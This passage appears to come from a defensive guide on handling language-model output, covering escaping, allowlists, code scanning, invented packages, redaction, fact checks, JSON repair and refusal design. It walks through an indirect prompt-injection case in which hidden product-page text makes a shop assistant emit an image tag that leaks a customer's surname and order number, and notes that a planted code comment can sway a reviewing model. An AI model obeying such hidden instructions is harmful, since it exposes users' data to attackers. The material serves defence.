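| Database | Text meant as a value changes the query | Send values separately from the query |
| Shell, which runs typed commands | The text runs as a command | Never pass output to it directly |
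| File system | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | Work out the full path and check it |
| Terminal | Hidden control codes alter the display | Strip the codes |

A parameterised query sends the database a fixed command separately from the values it uses, so a surname containing database commands is treated only as a surname. This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and the system runs it. Giving the feature a read-only database account would prevent the deletion, whatever the model wrote.

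Defences in the systems that receive a model's output are stronger than those inside the model. Respan explains that a database can distinguish a command from a value, but a language model receives its instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

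### One answer with an image in it

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant to summarise a seller's product page and check order 4471. Hidden text on the page manipulates the model. Its answer contains an HTML heading, a good summary and an image tag. The image's address is on pics.example, a server the shop doesn't control, and ends with the customer's surname and order number.

Browsers fetch images automatically, so the customer would not have to click anything. To display this image, the browser would send the full address to pics.example, where the server's owner could read the surname and order number in the log. The image could be a single transparent pixel. OWASP's references include a report of a similar attack on ChatGPT's web version, in which images could expose a user's chat data.

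The shop has three defences, and any one of them would stop this leak.

*Escaping* replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser only displays as those characters. In HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser shows the image tag as text and sends no request. Escaping also removes the heading's formatting, so many chat services let the model write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and convert it to HTML. A Markdown image contains no `<`, so escaping leaves it unchanged and the conversion turns it into a real image tag. A service that converts Markdown must therefore clean the resulting HTML, keeping only harmless tags such as headings and lists.

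An *allowlist* of destinations lets the service keep some images and links. The software extracts the server name from each address and compares it with a list of approved names. Since pics.example isn't on the list, the software removes the image and displays the rest of the answer. The comparison has to be exact, because a rule that accepts any address containing "shop.example" would also accept "shop.example.pics.example", which belongs to the owner of pics.example. The list also offers no protection if an approved site forwards requests to other sites or lets outsiders read its logs.

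A *content security policy* is a set of rules that the shop's server sends with the page and the customer's browser enforces. The rule `img-src 'self'` allows images only from the shop's own site. If a programming error lets the image tag through the first two defences, the browser still refuses to fetch the image. Other rules can stop scripts the shop didn't approve. But the policy doesn't stop a customer from clicking an ordinary link to a hostile site, and it has no effect in an email program or a terminal.

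These defences don't need to recognise attacks. Escaping treats every answer the same way, so it has no threshold to set. A classifier trained to spot malicious answers would need one, and at the low base rates discussed earlier, most of its flags would probably be wrong.

Escaping and the allowlist check have to happen, and the policy has to be in place, before the browser receives the tag. In a streamed answer, the browser may request the image as soon as the tag is complete, and deleting the answer afterward can't undo the request.

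### Four checks on generated code

Generated code needs different treatment, because the user wants it to run. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a small Python service that lets customers look up their orders by surname. The result looks tidy but has four flaws:

- It pastes the surname straight into the text of a database query.
- It contains a working payment key, copied from another file in the project.
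- It imports a package that does not exist.
- It shows any logged-in customer anyone else's orders.

**Static analysis** examines code without running it. The simplest tools search for risky patterns, such as a call to a function that executes text as code. Better ones trace data through the program. Such a tool would mark the surname as untrusted where it enters from the web, follow it through each assignment, and report a flaw if the surname reaches the query without passing through a safe function. This finds the first flaw reliably, but it would also raise a false alarm if the developer had already cleaned the surname with a function that the tool didn't recognise.

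The tool would probably miss the fourth flaw, because the query for another customer's orders is valid and nothing in the code specifies who may see what. Chat answers are also hard to check because they often contain only a dozen lines of a much larger program. If the surname enters in a file that the tool can't see, the tool can't trace it.

**Secret scanning** looks for passwords and keys. Many providers start their keys with a fixed sequence of characters, which makes those keys easy to find. For others, scanners measure how random a string looks, usually by its entropy:

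*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. Eight identical characters score 0 bits and eight different ones score 3. The word "password" scores 2.75, because only the "s" repeats, so at that length the measure hardly separates a word from a random key. It works better on long strings but still flags harmless ones, such as the 40-character identifiers for code versions, which are public but typically score about 3.7 bits. It also misses weak passwords such as "summer", which score low.

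Some scanners try a suspected key with its provider to see whether it works. This removes most false positives, including the dummy keys that models often write in examples, but it sends the key over the network. The developer should replace a real key even if it has been deleted from the answer, because the model had access to it and it may also be in logs or earlier answers.

**Dependency checks** look up each package that the code uses in a registry, the public catalogue from which developers install packages. They flag any package that has no entry, such as one the model invented. A second lookup, in a database of known vulnerabilities, can find real packages whose versions have security flaws.

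A package that exists isn't necessarily safe. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and put malware under it, and a check that only confirms the package exists will then pass. OWASP mentions this danger in its entry on output handling. A stricter check also covers the package's age, number of downloads and maintainers. The strictest allows only packages that the organisation has already approved, which is safer but blocks many good ones.

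**Tests in an isolated environment**, often called a sandbox, run the code without real credentials, customer data or open network access. The invented package would cause an immediate error. A test that submits a surname containing database commands would expose the first flaw, and a test in which one customer requests another's orders would expose the fourth. But someone has to think of those tests, and if the same model writes the code and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both.

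Passing tests are also weak evidence of how code handles untested inputs. Code that fails on one value in four billion will pass almost any practical set of random tests, and an attacker who reads the code may still find that value. Isolating generated code matters as much as testing it, because isolation limits the damage when the code does something unexpected.

### How often generated code is unsafe

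In July 2025, Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, published the results of giving 80 coding tasks to more than 100 language models and checking the code with its own static analyser. The models introduced a security flaw in 45 per cent of cases. The failure rate varied widely by type of flaw. About 86 per cent of the relevant answers failed to protect a web page against injected scripts, while about a fifth left a database query open to injection.

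The gap makes sense because a safe database query is almost always written the same way, so a model can learn the pattern, while protecting a web page depends on where each piece of text came from and where it will appear. A short task may not include that information.

The 45 per cent figure is not an estimate for code written today, because the models tested are now well over a year old and every task left room for a known type of flaw, which much everyday code does not. The analyser's errors also affect the figure, and Veracode has a commercial interest in reporting a high one. The result does show that working code can still be insecure, so a deployer should measure security separately.

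In the largest published test for invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

A rate of 5.2 per cent per package adds up quickly. If a program uses five packages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented name is 1 − 0.948⁵, or about 23 per cent. (Errors probably cluster in programs on obscure subjects, so the true share of affected programs would be lower.)

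The invented package names were also predictable. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, and 43 per cent of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore run a popular model, collect the names it keeps inventing, and register them. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and a current coding assistant that searches the registry before it answers should do far better. Even if invented names are now rare, there is little reason to omit the registry check, because it takes almost no effort.

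### Finding and removing personal data

A response may contain personal data from a document, a customer database or the model's training data. Checks use patterns to find data with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers, and a trained model to find names, addresses and other data without one.

Software that finds card numbers by pattern can reduce false matches by also testing the last digit, which is a check digit. The software doubles every second digit, starting with the one next to the check digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the resulting digits, including the check digit. The total is divisible by ten for a valid number. Any 16 digits fit the pattern, but only one random number in ten passes this test.

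Suppose a shop's responses contain 1,000 numbers of 16 digits, of which 50 are card numbers and 950 are order numbers. If the software checks only for the 16-digit pattern, it flags all 1,000, and its precision is 5 per cent. If it also tests the check digit, it flags the 50 card numbers and about 95 order numbers, and precision rises to 34 per cent. Neither version finds a card number that the model has written out in words.

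Names are harder to detect because words like "Will", "May" and "Paris" are only sometimes names, and "Parkinson" may refer to a patient or a disease. A model trained mostly on English names will miss more names from other languages, so people with those names get less protection. Some text identifies a person without containing any item on the usual lists, as "the only midwife on the island" does for anyone who lives there.

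When the software finds something to redact, it usually replaces it with a label such as [NAME] or [PHONE]. Numbering the labels keeps the text readable, so that "[NAME 1] owes [NAME 2] £50" still makes sense. Redacting too much can do harm, for example by deleting a poisons helpline's number from an urgent answer. The deployer can prevent this with a list of public numbers that the software must leave alone.

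A detector also can't determine whether a disclosure is wrong. Customers should be able to see the delivery address on their own orders but strangers should not, and a detector will find the same address in either answer. The better safeguard is to check the user's permissions before the model receives the record, and to use detection for anything that check misses.

Redacting sensitive data only from the displayed answer leaves copies elsewhere. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 list includes logs, reasoning traces and the data a model sends to other programs as possible sources of leaks, and applies the same redaction rules to them as to the answer.

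### Where a model should review, and where rules should decide

A language model can review code for flaws that fixed rules can't express. For example, if its instructions include the requirement that customers may see only their own orders, it could detect that an order lookup service never checks who is making the request. It can also review a static analyser's warnings and explain which ones look like false alarms, which saves developers time.

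But the reviewer also reads untrusted text, so a comment in the code claiming that the security team has already approved it might sway the verdict. The verdict can also change from one run to the next, and the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, just as Karne's monitors tended to miss the same requests.

Systems should use fixed rules for any check whose condition can be stated exactly, such as whether a server is on a list, a package exists, or an account has permission to delete. Using a model for these checks only adds a chance of error. It is sensible to let the reviewing model raise additional flags but never cancel a block imposed by a fixed rule. If the rule is wrong, a person should change it.

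Fixed rules are most justified when the output causes an action. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a chatbot passes its response unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises developers never to execute model output automatically, and to limit privileges so that a failure does less damage. Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list and also works for a security company, recommends that software enforce policy between the model and any other system, and that a human approve anything hard to reverse (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent*).

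A coding assistant has to run the code it generates as part of its job, so an isolated environment is used to limit where that code can run and what it can reach.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a given property for every input in a stated range, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a program copies text, one byte at a time, into a 100-byte space whose positions are numbered from 0. If it starts at position 0, moves forward one position at each step, and writes only while the position is below 100, then no write can fall outside the space, however long the text is. Changing "below 100" to "at most 100", a one-symbol error in the code, breaks the proof because the program could then write one byte past the end.

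Proofs about real programs are very long, and people used to write them by hand. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

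In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already ran on the libraries. Fuzz tests feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test them all.

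Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. OpenNET gives a typical figure of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. No one could review that much text, but no one has to, because a separate program, the proof checker, tests every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The checker is small and itself verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing, a level of assurance that a reviewing model does not offer.

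Claude's attempts to prove that libraries were safe also exposed bugs, because a faulty library could not be proved safe. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. For those libraries, the safety guarantee applies to the repaired code.

The guarantee itself is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specific test programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Several things remain outside them:

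- Functions that the test programs never call have no guarantee.
- The proofs concern single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, which run different machine code.
- The proofs assume that the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux match the real ones.
- A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can still satisfy the proof.

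A written specification of the right answer can close the last gap. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. The standard served as the specification, as the fuzz tests did for the 123 libraries.

Code that an assistant has just written usually has neither a specification nor a proof that it meets one. Suppose an assistant writes an order-lookup service whose worst flaw is that it shows customers each other's orders. A proof that the service never crashes would not reveal this flaw, because the service can show the wrong orders without crashing. The developer would first have to specify that every order on the screen belongs to the customer who is logged in. A model could then try to prove that the code meets this requirement, and the proof would fail.

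## Checking facts and repairing format

A harmless, secure answer can still give a customer the wrong price. Models make such mistakes even when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a supplied text. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all of them, at 5.6 per cent.

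### Support and truth

A fact check can test whether the supplied sources support a claim or whether the claim is true, and the results can differ. If an assistant gives a shop's correct opening hours but no supplied document mentions them, the claim is true but unsupported. If a supplied document lists hours that the shop has since changed, a claim that matches the document is supported but false.

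Most automated checks test whether a document supports a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) uses a benchmark that counts a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't back it up. This standard suits a company that is responsible for its answers, because the company can control the documents.

Checking truth is harder because someone has to decide which sources to trust, and as of what date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, specified both the sources and the date in a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Average accuracy over all claims can therefore overstate how well a check works on the claims the user most needs.

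### One answer, four claims

Suppose a customer bought a kettle for £48. It arrived 12 days ago, the customer hasn't used it, and they now want to return it because they have changed their mind. The shop's assistant has the order record and this returns policy:

> Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery. Return postage is free for faulty items. For all other returns, we deduct £4.50 from the refund. We refund the original payment card within five working days of receiving the item.

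The assistant drafts this answer: "You can still return the kettle. Return postage is free. We'll refund your card within five working days of receiving the kettle. Your bank will usually show the money a day or two later."

The check first splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Return postage is free" becomes "return postage is free for a customer who has changed their mind". Without the added context, the claim might pass because it closely matches the policy's wording about faulty items.

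The check then searches the sources for the passage relevant to each claim. If the search misses the right passage, the check will flag a correct claim. Finally, the check compares each claim with its passage, and the software acts on the result.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can still return the kettle | Unused, delivered 12 days ago, limit of 30 days | Supported | Keep |
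| Return postage is free | £4.50 deduction unless the item is faulty | Contradicted | Revise |
| The refund reaches the card within five working days of receipt | Same terms in the policy | Supported | Keep |
| The bank shows the money a day or two later | None | Not found | Remove, or mark as unconfirmed |

The claim about the bank may well be true, so marking it is a reasonable alternative to removing it. The postage claim needs to be revised. If the software deleted it, the remaining text would pass a support check, which detects unsupported statements but not missing ones, and the customer would still expect £48 and receive £4.50 less.

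The revised sentence might be "We'll deduct £4.50 for return postage, so you'll get £43.50 back". It contains a new figure, so the check has to run again.

Checking an answer in parts seems to help. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that checks each part of a claim with up to three models. Among news summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of the 57 that were unsupported, while one of its component models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. In about half of the cases that only the full system got right, it did better because checking one sentence at a time isolated a single wrong detail.

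### How accurate support checks are

A small entailment model is trained to judge whether anyone who accepts a passage must also accept a claim. A model judge is a general language model instructed to compare the claim with the passage. "Decision models" are a newer commercial type that falls between the two, returning a label and a probability but no text.

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 human-labelled claims. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson's system scores 79.5 per cent, level with the best published model. On ExpertQA, the part of the test with long answers to specialist questions, the leading systems all score about 60 per cent.

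Systems with similar average scores can make very different errors. Hobbs and Hinson's system keeps 81.9 per cent of supported claims and catches 77.2 per cent of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, keeps 89.1 per cent but catches only 66.6 per cent.

The chance of a false flag grows with the number of claims in an answer. If the full system wrongly flags 18.1 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in an answer with four supported claims is 1 − 0.819⁴, or 55 per cent. For the more lenient component model it is 37 per cent. A short returns policy should be easier to check than these benchmark documents, but a deployer that withholds every answer with a flagged claim could still withhold many correct ones.

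Do Rosario and Atef compared a decision model called Jev with a frontier judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3 per cent for Jev and 73.8 per cent for Astra. But Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2 per cent), while Astra passed 28 (14.1 per cent). Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

They also tried a cascade that sent Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra. It matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost but passed 19.2 per cent of unsupported claims. Sending Astra the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was not useful for choosing which verdicts to recheck.

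Delay matters too if the user is waiting. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) ran several detectors on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages.

| Method | F1 | Delay per response |
|---|---|---|
| Small model judge (3 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 41 ms |
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.58 | 131 ms, on an older chip |
| LettuceDetect-large, which marks unsupported words | 0.79 | 81 ms |
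| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large and the probe, averaged | 0.82 | at least 198 ms |

The small judge scored badly because it almost never labeled anything unsupported. The comparison is also unfair to MiniCheck, because LettuceDetect and the probe were trained on RAGTruth's own training set.

Unlike the activation probes described earlier, the probe uses the internal states of a separate model that reads the finished response, so it also works for deployers who have no access to the internals of the model that wrote the response.

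### Asking the same question ten times

When there is no trusted source to check an answer against, the software can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. The usual measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and applies the same entropy formula as secret scanning, with *p* as the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the shop's assistant answers the postage question ten times without access to the policy. If six answers are "free", three are "£4.50" and one is "£3", the entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero.

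A weakness of semantic entropy is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the entropy is zero. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on seven benchmarks in *From Tokens to Semantics*. Among questions that a model got wrong, the share on which all its sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39 per cent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial texts.

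In tests by Pawar and colleagues, semantic entropy was little better than chance at distinguishing GPT-5.4's wrong answers from its right ones. It gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 48 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark, with ties counted as half. A score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens did so 56 to 81 per cent of the time.

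Rephrasing the question may reveal errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from those that recur under any phrasing. Only an outside source can expose the recurring errors. Sampling also costs five to ten times as much as generating one answer, according to work that Rathmayr and colleagues cite. A deployer that has a relevant document should check answers against it instead of sampling.

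### Rules and logic

Code can check some facts without a model, by comparing the prices, dates and order numbers in an answer with the database. But even a simple rule can go wrong on free text. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the test set, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. In the kettle example, a crude version of this rule would reject "it arrived 12 days ago", because the order record contains only the delivery date.

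A logical check translates the policy and the answer into formulas. The postage rule becomes "if the item is not faulty, the deduction is £4.50", and the draft answer becomes "the item is not faulty, and the deduction is zero". A program called a solver then proves that the two can't both be true.

The solver reasons exactly, but the translation into formulas may contain errors. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate sentences into logic. On a standard set of logic problems, its first attempt matched the reference formula 44 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts matched 55 per cent of the time. A translation typically took about 4 seconds, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models may well be more accurate, but several seconds is a long delay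 to add to a chat.

One way to reduce the delay is to translate the policy into code in advance. In *interwhen* (2026), a frontier model turns each rule of a written policy into code that can check any number of answers. People can review that code before the service uses it. The method suits a rule such as the £4.50 deduction much better than "respond as soon as possible" or "prioritise customer satisfaction". *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports a related limit in a system where a model extracts the facts of a case and a solver applies the rules. When the policy is subjective, errors in extracting the facts reduce the benefit.

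### Why a citation may not support its sentence

If the assistant had put a link to the returns policy after "Return postage is free", the link would have worked and the page would have covered return postage, but the claim would still have been wrong for this customer. A check that only opens links finds invented sources but misses this error.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the claim less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

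Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when models were allowed to search more. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that a model with many more passages to combine is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one.

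Their method probably makes the figures somewhat low. If a paragraph has one citation at the end, the method applies it to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it for only the last one. The judge, a language model, also failed any claim it was unsure about. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that another benchmark, from 2025, put citation accuracy at 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither gives a general error rate. Even at 94 per cent, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support their claims.

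### Repairing a refund record

When software rather than a person receives the output, format matters as well as content. Suppose the customer returns the kettle and the assistant has to send the payment system a refund record in JSON, a standard text format for data. The shop's schema, which is a description of the fields a record must have, requires three:

- `order_id`, a string of digits
- `amount_pence`, a whole number
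- `reason`, which must be `changed_mind`, `faulty` or `not_received`.

The model writes:

```
{"order_id": "4471", "amount_pence": "£48.00", "reason": "changed mind",}
```

The software first parses the text, which means converting it into fields and values. Parsing fails because JSON doesn't allow a comma before the closing bracket. The software returns the draft to the model with the error message, and the model removes the comma.

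The second draft parses, so the software validates it against the schema. This finds two more faults, since the amount is text instead of a whole number and "changed mind" lacks its underscore. The model gets both messages and writes a third draft:

```
{"order_id": "4471", "amount_pence": 4800, "reason": "changed_mind"}
```

This record is valid, but the amount is wrong. The customer paid £48 and the policy deducts £4.50, so the refund should be 4350, not 4800. A schema can require a whole number, or one below some maximum, but 4800 satisfies both. The shop needs a separate rule that calculates the refund from the order and compares it with the record. Better still, the shop's own code could fill in the amount instead of the model.

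Models often produce records that are valid in format but contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4 produced valid records 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of its values were exactly right, and 46.9 per cent of its records had no errors. Not all of these errors would matter in practice, because the scoring was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American".

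The software could have fixed the comma itself, because there is only one sensible way to do it. Guessing values is riskier. A program that converts "48.00" into a whole number might produce 48, and the customer would get 48 pence.

### Choosing only valid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

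new probability = old probability ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has just written `"amount_pence":` and gives a quotation mark a 60 per cent chance, a token that starts with 4 a 30 per cent chance, and other digits a 10 per cent chance. The quotation mark would start a string, so the software rules it out. *Z* is 0.4, and the chance of a token that starts with 4 rises to 75 per cent.

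This method would have prevented all three format faults in the refund record, but not the wrong amount. Validation is still necessary. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that common schema languages can't express some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree.

### Do format rules make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that models answer less accurately when they must also produce JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this on maths, science and logic questions with four output formats. Asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Adding constrained decoding brought the loss to 2.3 to 8.7 points, so most of the loss came from the request.

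Recent closed models did much better. Three of the four that Lee and colleagues tested performed almost as well, or better, when the prompt asked for a format. Constrained decoding could still lower scores sharply. It raised GPT-5.4-nano's maths score by about 2 points in JSON but lowered it by 59 points in XML.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that people blame constrained decoding for the effects of different prompts. They prove that if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows the correct answer, the constraint can't make that answer less likely. The answer's new probability is its old one divided by the product of the *Z* values at each decoding step, and that product is at most 1.

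Constraints based on knowledge of the task can even improve accuracy. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only answers of exactly four letters. This raised the accuracy of one small model from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent. But the proof doesn't apply if the model has to reason inside the constrained format, because the format may change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoning inside JSON could be worse than reasoning freely.

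The most worrying result comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every record was valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when decoding was constrained, but constrained decoding cut the share of correct records from 91.5 to 48 per cent. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

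Ray's result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If every record was valid without the constraint, the constraint should have had almost nothing to remove. It may have forced an order or spacing of the fields that the model wouldn't have chosen, while the validator accepted any order or spacing. Either way, a deployer that counted only valid records would have noticed no difference.

Both sides largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter model to write directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format, its writing score fell by 6.8 points. When it wrote plain text first and reformatted it in a second step, the score fell by only 0.5 points. The second step takes extra time and tokens. It is probably unnecessary for a short JSON record from a current closed model, but small models that run on a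 phone or laptop may well need it.

### When to stop retrying

Retries fix most format errors. Verma had nine models produce a series of three records for each question and let them retry any record that failed validation up to three times. The models completed 948 of 973 series, or 97 per cent.

Most of the failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5. All 475 of its first attempts failed to parse because it put every record inside Markdown code markers. About half passed on the second attempt, after the model received the error message, and all but 24 passed eventually. Those 24 had a text field that was too long from the first attempt, but the first error message reported only the parsing failure. Verma suggests removing the markers, validating the contents, and reporting every fault at once, though the study did not test whether this reduces retries. In the refund example, software that removed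 the stray comma itself and then validated the record could have reported the other two faults in its first message.

The 24 records also show why repair attempts need a limit, since the same field was too long on all four attempts. After two or three failed repairs, another is unlikely to help, so the software should switch to a fallback or pass the case to a person.

Factual repairs need a tighter limit than format repairs because support checks make mistakes, whereas a parser always gives the same result for the same text. Suppose a model gets a certain fact wrong every time, and the check misses 23.2 per cent of unsupported claims, as Jev did. If the software allows four attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes rises from 23.2 per cent to 1 − 0.768⁴, or 65 per cent. Misses on similar sentences are probably not independent, so the real increase would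 be smaller, but each retry still adds some risk. One factual repair, with the correct passage included in the instruction, is a sensible default.

Every repair also produces new text that the earlier safety checks have not covered. A model that rewrites an answer to correct the postage might add the customer's telephone number from the order record, or drop a warning that an earlier check had required. The software should repair the format first, then check the facts, and then run the safety and privacy checks on the exact version to be released. If any check leads to another change, the new version goes through all of them again, and the attempt counts towards the same overall limit. The software should escape the text last, just before displaying it. The payment system should receive only the final approved record, since sending it each draft could refund the customer several times.

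## Presenting, replacing or escalating a response

The table lists what the deployer's software can do with the final version of a response, roughly from least to most intrusive. Severity is how much harm the response could do if the flag is right, and confidence is how likely the flag is to be right.

| Action | Severity | Confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Negligible | No flag | A recipe |
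| Release with a label or warning | Low | Low or medium | A claim that the sources don't confirm |
| Rewrite | Any, if the fault can be fixed | High, and the check has located the fault | A dose without its daily maximum |
| Answer in part | High for some details only | High about which details | How a pesticide harms the body, without how to concentrate it |
| Switch to another model | High | Low or medium | A borderline virology question |
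| Refuse | High | High | A synthesis route for a nerve agent |
| Send to a person | Risk to life, or a pattern over many conversations | Any | A threat against a named classmate |

One check can lead to several of these actions at different scores, because a wrong warning costs much less than a wrong refusal. Suppose a harmful response does 100 units of harm. A warning prevents a tenth of that, and costs 1 unit when it appears on a harmless answer. A refusal prevents nine-tenths, but costs 50 units when it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the response is harmful, the expected gains are

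warning: 10*p* − (1 − *p*)

refusal: 90*p* − 50(1 − *p*)

The warning is worth showing once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent, and refusing is better above 38 per cent. If the response could do ten times as much harm, these thresholds would fall to about 1 and 6 per cent. A service can therefore reasonably add a warning to a doubtful claim about postage but refuse an equally doubtful request about nerve agents.

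### Refusals and substitutes

A user who gets a refusal needs to know that it was deliberate, which part of the request caused it, and what the system can still help with. If the refusal may be a mistake, the user also needs a way to contest it. A message such as "something went wrong" provides none of this, and most people will try again.

A refusal should leave out the dangerous detail. It should also leave out the safety check's score and the words that triggered the check, because an attacker could use those to adjust the request until it passes. It shouldn't accuse the user, because the flag may well be a false positive.

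In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's real motive made hardly any difference. These ratings don't show that partial answers are safe, because a patient attacker could still assemble a procedure from several of them.

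*ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, contains examples of good and bad refusals. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for a minimum calorie count, ChatGPT replied, "I won't give you a minimum calorie number to restrict to". It also repeatedly told the tester to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. In another test, ChatGPT declined to role-play a person threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. Software that identifies refusals by their opening words would score both responses as successes.

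If a different model answers, the system should tell the user so next to the answer. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some emotional conversations in ChatGPT to another model, one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the model if asked, but some paying users complained that OpenAI had replaced the model they had chosen without telling them. A notice reveals to an attacker that a check flagged the message, but an attacker probing the system can often guess that from the weaker answer. Without a notice, a scientist comparing models may miss the switch and blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes.

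### How people react to warnings

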